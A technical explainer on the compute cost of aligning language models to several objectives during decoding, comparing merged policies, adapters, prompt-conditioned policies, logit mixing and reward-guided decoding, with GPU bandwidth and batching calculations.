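# The inference cost of aligning language models to several objectives during decoding

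## Background: several objectives and how a model generates text

Multi-objective alignment is the task of making a language model balance several qualities that people want from its responses, where more of one often means less of another. These qualities are called *objectives*, and they include helpfulness, harmlessness, humour, brevity and faithfulness to a source text. Developers can set the balance during training or during decoding, the stage at which the finished model generates a response. Decoding-time methods require less training, and some give finer control over the balance. However, they usually need more computation for every response, because several models have to run instead of one.

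Lee, Cho and Park (2026) illustrate the conflict in *Which Preferences to Train On?* by asking one model which animals a person can hunt for fun, under three weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, elk, moose and bear, and recommends hunting as a way to spend time outdoors. With the weight split evenly, it gives much the same list but adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it only apologises and refuses. A hunting outfitter and a homework service for children would reasonably choose different weightings.

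### Objectives, rewards and preference weights

Training or steering a model towards an objective requires a *reward*, a number $r(x,y)$ that measures how well a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ meets the objective. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single score. Developers train the reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the preferred response gets the higher score. Most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. That probability is 73% when the difference is one point and 88% when it is two points.

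The conflict between objectives also appears in reward models. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers picked the better of two responses when asking for help, and the more harmful one when trying to provoke the model. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both sets largely worked, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models.

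Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found the same conflict in 54 newer reward models. On an easy set of helpfulness comparisons, the models trained only for harmlessness picked the right response 18% of the time, against 87% for the models trained for helpfulness. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the model trained on both objectives answered only about 57% correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Bai and colleagues saw the tension ease with size, so the figures probably overstate the loss in a large model.

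*Preference weights* state how much each objective counts for a given user or request. For $k$ objectives they are numbers $w_1,\dots,w_k$, none of them negative, that sum to one, and the quantity to maximise is the weighted reward

$$r_w(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

Suppose a full answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 and 5. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the full answer has the higher weighted sum, 3.4 to 1.0. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the refusal does, 3.5 to 1.9. The sum makes sense only if the rewards have comparable scales, since a reward model with a much wider range of scores will dominate whatever the weights. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) therefore standardises each reward separately before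 adding them.

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The probability that the policy $\pi$ generates the whole response $y$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

### One formula for training and for steering

A policy that simply maximises reward degenerates. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Real rewards have a further weakness, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned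 from. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away from the base model is penalized. According to *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), too large a $\beta$ leaves the base model almost unaligned, while too small a $\beta$ lets the policy exploit flaws in the reward and lose coherence.

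This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The aligned policy multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ only rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the base model generates two responses equally often and the reward of one is higher by one point, the aligned policy generates that response about 2.7 times as often as the other with $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as often with $\beta=0.1$. A response that the base model never generates keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

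For several objectives, the weighted reward $r_w$ replaces $r$. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, each objective contributes its own factor, and a separate model can supply each factor. Logit mixing relies on this property.

The formula defines a target but not how to reach it. One way is to train a network until its probabilities come close to $\pi^{*}$. The new policy then runs without the reward model. The other way is to leave the base model unchanged and apply the reward factor while it generates. Korbak and colleagues treat the two as different methods of approximating the same distribution, much as a statistician may fit a curve to a distribution or draw samples from it. On this view, the choice between them depends on accuracy and computation. Training requires computation once, in advance, while applying the reward factor during generation adds computation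 to every response.

The main obstacle to steering is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{450}$ possible responses of just 100 tokens. Most decoding-time methods avoid this sum by working on one token at a time. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) applies the same objective to the next token alone, with the base model frozen, so the normalising sum runs only over the vocabulary. The method then needs to score each partial response by the reward expected once the base model has completed it. Reward-guided methods differ mainly in how they obtain such a score.

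### Five families of methods

The most direct approach trains a separate model for every weighting. Researchers call this multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a policy against a reward model. It optimises exactly the balance a user asked for, but eleven weightings require eleven training runs. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups* that a coarse grid of weightings will not serve everybody, because small changes in preference can shift the best solution considerably.

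Rame and colleagues instead propose a *merged policy*. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same initial model for each objective, then average the copies' parameters in proportion to the preference weights. This produces a single ordinary model with no computational overhead when it runs. Averaging works only if the copies stay close enough together that the parameter settings between them also perform well. Rame and colleagues observed this for models that share their pre-training, but averaging fails for models trained from scratch.

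A *conditioned policy* is a single model that takes the weights as part of its input. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the desired reward values in the prompt and fine-tunes the model to match them. MAESTRO (Lee and colleagues) starts the prompt with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and trains the model by reinforcement learning on the reward with those weights.

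*Logit mixing* also begins with one model per objective but keeps the models separate. All of them run on the same text, and the software combines their next-token scores in proportion to the objectives' weights before it picks a token. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call their version multi-objective decoding (MOD).

*Reward-guided decoding* leaves the base model unchanged and trains only reward models, which alter the base model's probabilities at each step. GenARM (Xu et al., 2025) uses one autoregressive reward model per objective. Each is built like a language model and scores every possible next token in one run. PARM (Lin, Jiang et al., 2025) replaces these models with a single reward model that takes the preference weights as input.

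The families compare as follows for $k$ objectives and $N$ different weightings. The counts come from Shi and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues.

| Family | Example | Models trained | Models run for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model per weighting | MORLHF | $N$ | 1 |
| Merged policy | Rewarded Soups | $k$ | 1 |
| Conditioned policy | Rewards-in-Context, MAESTRO | 1 | 1 |
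| Logit mixing | MOD | $k$ | $k$ |
| Reward-guided decoding, one reward model per objective | GenARM | $k$ reward models | 1 base model and $k$ reward models |
| Reward-guided decoding, shared reward model | PARM | 1 reward model | 1 base model and 1 reward model |

The table counts models without regard to their size, which can matter more than their number. Lin and colleagues steered a frozen model of 65 billion parameters with a reward model of 7 billion, about a ninth its size. Some methods also don't fit their row exactly. For example, Conditional Language Policy, a conditioned method that works through the model's parameters, trains $k+1$ models and runs one.

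There are reasons to accept the larger numbers in the last column. With three objectives weighted equally, Shi and colleagues measured a 12.8% higher overall reward for logit mixing than for merged parameters. Logit mixing requires only that the models share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, whereas merging requires the same architecture and the same starting point. Shi and colleagues could therefore combine models of 13 billion and 7 billion parameters, which cannot be merged by averaging. Reward guidance lets people align a very large model that they could not afford to train. However, *MATO* (2026) argues that these methods still need a trained token-level reward model for each preference, which adds an expense for every new objective.

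Papers in this field often compare methods by how much compute training takes. On one task with two objectives, Lee and colleagues report about 102 GPU hours for eleven separately trained models, 18.5 for Rewarded Soups, 20.1 for Rewards-in-Context and 9.0 for MAESTRO (a GPU is the processor on which most models train and run). All four approaches produce a policy that can generate text without other models, so the comparison of training compute is fair. Ranking logit mixing or reward guidance this way would miss the extra compute they use while the model generates text.

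### How a model generates text

A language model generates a response one token at a time. In each *forward pass*, it runs the text so far through its layers and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A simple function then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the next pass, stopping when it picks a token that marks the end. A response of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes, which must run in sequence because each needs the token from the one before.

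In the first pass, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel, and the speed of the GPU's arithmetic is usually the limit. In the decode phase that follows, each pass produces one new token. These passes need little arithmetic, but the GPU still has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory each time, and *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes decode as typically limited by memory. An extra model adds its own parameters to fetch for each token. It also has to read the prompt, which can be longer than the response. In a 2024 trace of conversations on Microsoft's Azure service, reproduced in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025), the median prompt had 928 tokens and the median response had 41.

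To process a new token, the model's attention layers compare it with all the earlier ones, using two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. These vectors do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and each request needs its own.

Servers usually process several requests together. A *batch* is a group of requests that go through the same forward pass, so the GPU fetches the parameters once for the whole group. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) describes continuous batching, now in general use, in which requests join and leave the batch as they start and finish. Memory limits the batch size because the KV caches of all the requests have to fit on the GPU alongside the model. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) explains that one long prompt in a batch delays the next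 token for every other request.

Specialised models need not be complete copies. An *adapter*, most often of the kind called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small set of matrices added to a shared base model. Karouzos and Aletras keep one adapter per objective and compute each layer's parameters as

$$W(w)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,B_iA_i,$$

where $W_0$ is the base model's own matrix, which never changes, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and $B_i$ and $A_i$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank $r$. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 8, an adapter holds about 65,000 numbers against the layer's 16.8 million, or 0.4%. If the software adds up the weighted adapters before generation begins, as this formula allows, one policy of ordinary size remains. Logit mixing needs the separate outputs of each specialist, so the base model has to process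 the text once for every adapter. The adapters then save storage but leave most of the computation in place.

Two measures describe generation speed. *Latency* is the time that one request waits. Agrawal and colleagues divide it into the time to the first token, which includes any queueing and the reading of the prompt, and the time between later tokens. *Throughput* is the number of tokens that given hardware generates per second across all requests. The same slowdown can affect users and operators differently. Agrawal and colleagues put typical reading speed at about six tokens a second, so a chat service that drops from 40 to 20 tokens a second for each user still generates text faster than people read it. If throughput has also halved, the operator needs twice the hardware to serve the same number of users. A programmer waiting for a complete suggestion is more likely to notice the slowdown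 than someone reading a chat response as it appears.

Logit mixing and reward-guided decoding run at least one additional model at every step of generation, for every user and for as long as the service runs. How much more computation does the extra control require once the system is in use?

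## What a single merged policy costs to run

A merged policy is the natural baseline for measuring the overhead of logit mixing or reward guidance. It can follow a chosen set of preference weights while generating text with a single model that has as many parameters as the base model. Its speed depends mainly on the GPU's memory bandwidth and arithmetic throughput.

### The time to generate one token

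In each decoding step, the GPU has to fetch every parameter of the model once. A model with $N$ parameters, each stored in $s$ bytes, occupies $Ns$ bytes, so fetching it takes at least $Ns/\mathrm{BW}$ seconds, where $\mathrm{BW}$ is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For each new token, every parameter also takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A batch of $B$ requests therefore needs about $2NB$ operations, which take $2NB/F$ seconds on a GPU that performs $F$ operations per second. The GPU can fetch some parameters while it computes with others, so the slower of the two activities sets the minimum time:

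$$t \;\ge\; \max\left\{\frac{Ns}{\mathrm{BW}},\; \frac{2NB}{F}\right\}.$$

*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) gives the same bound but adds the KV cache to the bytes the GPU must fetch. The batch size appears only in the arithmetic term, because the GPU fetches the parameters once for the whole batch.

A model of 7 billion parameters in 16-bit precision occupies 14 GB, at two bytes per parameter, as *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) also calculates. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the B200, a common data-centre GPU. NVIDIA advertises 36,000 trillion for a server with eight of these GPUs, or 4,500 trillion each, but that figure applies only to sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip half of the numbers. Halving it for an ordinary model gives the same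 rate that SemiAnalysis lists.

Fetching 14 GB at 8 terabytes per second takes 1.75 milliseconds, so a single request can receive at most 571 tokens per second. The arithmetic for that request takes only 0.006 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and further requests can use them at almost no cost in speed. Arithmetic becomes the limit when the two terms are equal, at a batch size of

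$$B^{*}=\frac{sF}{2\,\mathrm{BW}}.$$

The number of parameters cancels out, so with two bytes per parameter, $B^*$ is the arithmetic speed divided by the bandwidth, or about 281 requests on a B200. Considering only the time spent on the parameters, a larger batch raises throughput up to that point without making each step take longer. Beyond it, the time per step grows in proportion to the batch, and throughput stops rising.

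NVIDIA is already selling the newer Rubin GPU in volume, though it still marks the chip's specifications as preliminary. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin systems earned the company $20 billion in one quarter.

| GPU | Memory | Bandwidth | 16-bit operations per second | Time per token, one request | Batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit |
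|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,250 trillion | 1.75 ms | 281 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 4,000 trillion | 0.64 ms | 182 |

The limit comes earlier on Rubin because its bandwidth has grown more than its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* lists the older H100's bandwidth as 3.3 terabytes per second, so the same model needs at least 4.2 milliseconds per token on that chip.

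These figures leave out the KV caches, which the requests in a batch cannot share. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook on running large models, therefore adds the cache as a separate term that always depends on bandwidth. If one request's cache occupies $C$ bytes, then

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{BC}{\mathrm{BW}}+\max\left\{\frac{Ns}{\mathrm{BW}},\; \frac{2NB}{F}\right\}.$$

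In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 2 7B (32 layers, each with 32 key-value heads of 128 numbers), the cache takes up about half a megabyte per token of text, or 0.52 GB for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Reading the cache of one such conversation adds 0.07 milliseconds to each step on a B200, but 32 of them add 2.1 milliseconds, which is more than reading the parameters takes. With 281 conversations, reading the caches takes about 18 milliseconds, ten times as long as reading the parameters. That batch size would keep the arithmetic units busy if only the parameters had to be read, but with the caches they spend most of the time waiting for memory.

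The size of the cache depends on the model's design. How To Scale Your Model calculates the minimum step time for LLaMA 2 13B on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens per request. Going from one request to eight raises that time from 5.0 to 12.1 milliseconds. If groups of attention heads share their keys and values, so that the cache is a fifth as large, the same change raises it only from 4.2 to 5.6 milliseconds.

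Real systems are slower than these minimums. One reason, according to *How To Scale Your Model*, is that software does not overlap fetching and computing perfectly. The gap can be large in research code. *MATO* reports 0.05 seconds per token for an ordinary policy of 8 billion parameters on A100 GPUs. An A100 has a bandwidth of 1.6 to 2 terabytes per second, depending on the version, so the minimum for a single request would be 8 to 10 milliseconds. Fixed overhead, such as the time the software takes to start each operation, probably explains much of the difference. This overhead is smaller on a well-tuned server, so the ratio between two methods' speeds may be different there.

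### Merging once

Rewarded Soups computes the parameters of the merged policy as

$$\theta(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ contains all the parameters of the model trained for objective $i$. If a parameter is 0.10 in the helpfulness model and 0.40 in the harmlessness model, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give it a value of 0.16. Rame and colleagues averaged four 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different reward, for one of their assistant experiments. The result still occupies 14 GB in 16-bit precision and still needs 1.75 milliseconds per token on a B200. The number of objectives makes no difference to the cost of each token.

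In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues also averaged the predictions of two networks instead of their parameters, and this worked better. They did not consider this a fair comparison, because averaging predictions doubles the compute needed for inference. They also show mathematically that averaging parameters approximates averaging predictions as long as the networks stay close to each other. By this argument, a merged policy approximates the averaged predictions with less compute, but the loss in quality has to be measured by experiment.

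Someone still has to choose the merging weights. The simplest rule is to use the user's preference weights directly. Alternatively, developers can generate responses with several mixtures and keep the mixture that scores best, which requires inference but no training. Testing eleven mixtures on 500 prompts, with responses of 200 tokens, means generating 1.1 million tokens. That is negligible for a service that generates billions of tokens with the chosen mixture, but it would matter if the developers repeated the search for every user.

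An operator who merges policies once and serves the result to everyone uses no extra compute per token, and neither does one who serves a policy trained directly for the same weighting of the objectives.

### When users choose different weights

If users choose their own weights, each choice produces a different set of parameters, so the claim that merging adds no overhead at inference needs qualification. Lin and colleagues note in their comparison of methods that Rewarded Soups merges its models according to the preference weights given at inference. The server can merge them when a request arrives, store merged copies, or leave the specialised parts unmerged.

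Merging on demand is quick if all the models are already in GPU memory. With three fully fine-tuned models of 7 billion parameters, the GPU reads 42 GB and writes 14 GB. That takes at least 7 milliseconds on a B200, the time needed to generate four tokens. Merging $k$ full models takes about as long as $k+1$ decoding steps for a single request. For three models, this adds 1.3% to the decoding time of a 300-token response and about 10% to that of a 41-token response. If the models are in the server's main memory instead, they have to reach the GPU over a much slower connection. A PCIe 5.0 link carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, so moving 42 GB takes two thirds of a second, which is longer than generating a 300-token response.

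Adapters make merging faster. The GPU reads the base model, adds the weighted adapters and writes the result, moving about 28 GB in 3.5 milliseconds, almost regardless of the number of objectives. It can move less if the adapters change only some of the matrices. When Lin and colleagues ran Rewarded Soups, they adapted only the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers. In a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, these matrices hold 1.6 billion parameters, and merging them takes about 0.8 milliseconds. The software has to add up the products $B_iA_i$, because averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately and then multiplying produces a different model.

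Changing the weights in the middle of a conversation also makes the KV cache out of date, because the old policy computed its keys and values and the new policy would have computed different ones. To match a fresh start with the new weights, the new policy has to process the whole conversation again. For 1,000 tokens, this takes at least 6 milliseconds of arithmetic on a B200, and more in practice.

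Keeping merged copies ready avoids repeated merging but uses a lot of memory. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings of two objectives, 66 of three and 1,001 of five. At 14 GB each, the copies occupy 154 GB, 924 GB and 14 terabytes. A B200 has 180 GB for models and caches, so the full set for two objectives barely fits and the set for three does not. An operator could keep the popular weightings on the GPU and load the others on request. Loading each copy over the same PCIe link takes about a fifth of a second.

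Batching is the more serious problem. Two requests with different merged policies cannot share one fetch of the parameters, so the GPU has to fetch both sets and run two forward passes. If a batch contains $m$ different weightings, and none of them has enough requests to reach the arithmetic limit, the step time becomes

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{BC+m\,Ns}{\mathrm{BW}}.$$

Suppose a B200 serves 32 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. With one merged policy for everyone, a step takes at least 3.8 milliseconds. If the users choose independently among eleven equally popular weightings, the batch contains between ten and eleven different weightings on average, and a step takes about 20 milliseconds. Throughput falls by four fifths, although each response still comes from a single model of ordinary size. With 32 different weightings, a step would take 58 milliseconds if the GPU had enough memory for all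 the copies.

Under these conditions, logit mixing can be faster. It applies the preference weights only after the forward passes, so requests with different weights can share a batch. Running three full models for all 32 conversations takes 11.5 milliseconds per step, because both the parameters and the caches triple. Merged copies are faster when the batch contains up to five different weightings and slower when it contains six or more.

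A large service can avoid much of this by sending all requests with the same weighting to the same GPU. If eleven GPUs each serve one of eleven weightings and all of them have enough requests, fixed merging keeps its full advantage. This works poorly for rare weightings, whose GPUs would run small batches, and it fails when every user has a different weighting.

Unmerged adapters solve the problem more generally. For an input vector $x$, a layer can compute

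$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,B_i(A_ix)$$

without ever constructing the merged matrix. The result is the same as with merging, apart from rounding. Every request uses the same $W_0$, $A_i$ and $B_i$, and only the $k$ numbers $w_i$ differ. The GPU can therefore process all weightings in one batch. Unlike logit mixing, this method combines the adapters inside each layer, so the base model processes the text only once and each request needs only one KV cache.

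In a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, three adapters of rank 8 add about 1.2% to the arithmetic and to the bytes fetched. The actual slowdown will be larger because the GPU also needs time to start the small operations that each adapter adds to every layer. The same approach doesn't help with fully fine-tuned models, because the GPU would have to fetch all $k$ versions of every layer.

The part that depends on the user can be even smaller. Lin and colleagues write the adapter in their reward model as $BW(w)A$, where only the small middle matrix changes with the preference weights. In their experiments, the part that varies has 16 numbers for each adapted matrix. They show that Panacea, a conditioned policy by Zhong and colleagues, is a special case in which the preference weights are on the diagonal of the middle matrix. Requests for such a policy could share a batch in the same way.

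### Putting the weights in the prompt

A conditioned policy avoids these problems, because all users share one set of parameters. In Rewards-in-Context, the target rewards come after the user's input, each with a marker for its objective. The software calculates these targets from the preference weights before generation begins. In the simplest version that Yang and colleagues use, the target for objective $i$ is

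$$R_i=\begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i\ge 1/k,\\[2pt] r_i^{\min}+k\,w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards in the training data. Suppose both rewards range from −3 to 3 and a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2. The prompt then asks for a helpfulness reward of 3.0 and a harmlessness reward of −0.6. This calculation takes no measurable time.

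A single merged policy needs a slightly longer prompt at inference. If each marker and number takes about seven tokens, three objectives add roughly 20. Processing these tokens takes about 0.1 milliseconds of arithmetic on a B200, and their keys and values add about 10 megabytes to the cache. For a batch of 32 conversations, the longer caches add 0.04 milliseconds to a 3.8-millisecond decoding step, or about 1%. Requests with different weights can share a batch because the weights are just text in the prompt.

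The position of this text in the prompt affects how much the server must recompute when the user asks for a new balance of objectives. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and those before it. If the targets come after the user's input, the server can keep the input's cache and process only the new targets. In MAESTRO the phrase about the weights comes first, so a new weighting changes the keys and values of everything that follows, and the server has to process the whole prompt again, as it does after switching to a different merged policy.

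Measurements in *MATO* support the low estimate. Rewards-in-Context and separately trained policies both take 0.05 seconds per token. A base model with no special training, given a description of the preferences in its prompt, takes 0.06 seconds per token with either two or ten objectives. Conditioning through the prompt therefore adds little time per token, although *MATO* finds that this base model follows the relative weights poorly.

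### How the baseline changes the overhead

The same method can look slow or fast depending on the baseline. Logit mixing with three fully fine-tuned models of 7 billion parameters needs at least 11.5 milliseconds per step for the 32 conversations on a B200. The following table shows that time divided by the minimum time for each possible baseline.

| Baseline | Time per step | Logit mixing takes |
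|---|---|---|
| Unguided base model | 3.8 ms | 3.0 times as long |
| One fixed merge for all users | 3.8 ms | 3.0 times as long |
| Unmerged adapters, any weights | 3.9 ms | 3.0 times as long |
| Conditioned policy, any weights | 3.9 ms | 3.0 times as long |
| Separate merged copies, eleven equally popular weightings | 20.4 ms | 0.6 times as long |

The unguided base model and the fixed merge have the same inference cost, but they are not equally good baselines, because the base model ignores the user's weights while the fixed merge serves one particular balance of objectives. If users need different balances, the relevant alternatives are unmerged adapters and conditioned policies, both of which are almost as fast as the fixed merge. The method in the last row is a poor way to serve merged policies, though it may be the only one available to an operator whose models have no adapters and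 whose users insist on their own weights.

With a single user, the choice matters less. Merging three full models on demand before a 41-token response adds 7 milliseconds to about 72 milliseconds of decoding. Logit mixing takes 2.7 times as long as merging and decoding combined, compared with three times as long as decoding alone.

Published estimates of relative cost also depend on the baseline. *MATO* reports that logit mixing with two objectives takes 0.12 seconds per token, which is 2.4 times the 0.05 seconds of a trained single policy and twice the 0.06 seconds of the prompted base model. Part of the difference between these ratios may come from rounding, since all three times have only two decimal places. The true ratio to the trained policy could be anywhere between 2.1 and 2.8.

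Some comparisons include no single policy. Lin and colleagues time three ways of guiding a 7-billion-parameter base model with smaller models. PARM, the fastest, takes 39 seconds for 512 tokens on an A40 GPU. These times rank the guided methods, but there is no time for the base model alone, so we can't tell how much time the guidance adds.

The size of the baseline matters even more when a small reward model guides a large base model. Lin and colleagues pair a 65-billion-parameter base model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. For a single request with a short text, where fetching parameters takes most of the time, the pair needs about 11% more time per token than the base model alone and about ten times as much as a merged policy of 7 billion parameters. The 11% is the inference overhead of the guidance, while the tenfold difference comes mostly from using a larger model. An operator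 who would otherwise serve the small model should use the tenfold figure.

Time per token also leaves out the length of the response. A policy that gives longer answers takes more time per answer, even if its time per token is the same. In one of *MATO*'s tests, changing only how the method accumulates its rewards shortened the average response by 7%, from 134 to 124 tokens.

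## Mixing the outputs of several models

The extra computation needed for logit mixing depends on the number of forward passes per token and on how the operator distributes them across the hardware. Multi-objective decoding (MOD) is a convenient first example because the derivation by Shi and colleagues determines exactly which models have to run.

### From weighted rewards to mixed probabilities

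MOD has no access to the reward models behind its $k$ specialised policies. It aims at the policy that training on the weighted reward would have produced. Shi and colleagues allow for a wider family of training objectives than the usual KL-penalised one. In their setting, each policy $\pi_i$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

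All the training runs start from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $f$ is convex with $f(1)=0$, so the penalty is zero when the policy matches the reference. Penalties of this form are called f-divergences. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the usual KL penalty, called *reverse* KL here to distinguish it from the version with the two distributions swapped.

If $f$ is smooth and strongly convex, and its slope $f'$ has no finite value at zero, the optimal policy has a closed form:

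$$\pi_i(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r_i(x,y)}{\beta}-Z_i(x)\right).$$

Here $(f')^{-1}$ is the inverse of the slope, and $Z_i(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the same equation for the reward gives $r_i=\beta f'(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta Z_i$. A trained policy and its reference model therefore determine the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the weighted reward gives the policy for any set of preference weights:

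$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)-Z(x)\right).$$

The rewards have dropped out, which is why MOD needs no reward model while it generates.

Mixing the policies can fail if the penalty does not meet the condition on the slope at zero. Without any penalty, each policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward for its objective. Suppose response A has the highest helpfulness reward, response B has the highest harmlessness reward, and response C has fairly high rewards for both. The two policies then generate only A and B, so nothing computed from them can identify C as the best compromise. Shi and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with penalties based on total variation or chi-squared distance.

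The constant $Z(x)$ is still a sum over every possible response. To avoid computing it, Shi and colleagues instead look for the response with the highest probability under the reference model among all responses whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. The response that maximises the formula without $Z(x)$ solves this problem, because any response with a higher reference probability and at least as high a weighted reward would score higher in the formula. The threshold is the weighted reward of the maximising response, so nobody can set it in advance.

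Finding the best complete response would still take too long, so MOD builds it greedily, choosing the token with the highest score at each step. Under reverse KL, $f'(u)=\log u+1$, and the reference model cancels because the weights sum to one. The rule becomes

$$y_t=\arg\max_{s}\;\prod_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(s\mid x,y_{<t})^{\,w_i}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum. The software can add the models' raw logits instead of their log-probabilities, because the two differ only by a constant for each model, which doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

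Suppose a helpful and a harmless model have to begin a response to a question about hunting, and only three tokens are possible.

| Token | Helpful model | Harmless model | Mixed, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Mixed, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| "Check" | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, the product is $0.60^{0.5}\times0.05^{0.5}=0.17$ for "Sure" and 0.35 for "Check". Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the probabilities in the table. With equal weights, MOD picks "Check", which neither model ranks first, because a low probability from either model sharply reduces a token's product. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it picks "Sure".

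The mathematical guarantee covers complete responses, not greedy choices of individual tokens. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that applying a response-level formula one token at a time may lower quality.

### Forward passes per token

Under reverse KL, MOD needs $k$ forward passes per token, one for each specialised model. The mixing itself adds little computation: combining three sets of 32,000 logits takes about 200,000 operations, compared with 14 billion for one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model. A model whose weight is zero can be skipped, so decoding for a user who cares about only one of three objectives can be as fast as with a single model. Beam search, which keeps several candidate responses at once, multiplies the number of sequences that every model has to process. Shi and colleagues used a single beam.

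The choice of $f$ determines whether the reference model also has to run. Its probabilities cancel for forward KL, where the rule becomes a weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities, and for the related α-divergences. They do not cancel for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the exact rule takes $k+1$ passes. Shi and colleagues did not run the extra pass, because their code avoids numerical problems by applying the reverse-KL rule even to models trained with the Jensen–Shannon penalty.

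The reference model is also needed under reverse KL if the weights do not sum to one, because it then keeps an exponent of $1-\sum_i w_i$. Applying two objectives at full strength, with a weight of one each, means multiplying the two specialised models and dividing by the reference model, which takes three passes. Negative weights need no extra pass if the weights still sum to one, but they can produce harmful output. When Shi and colleagues used weights of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the mixture recommended accelerants for burning down a house. A service that lets users choose their own weights should therefore limit the range.

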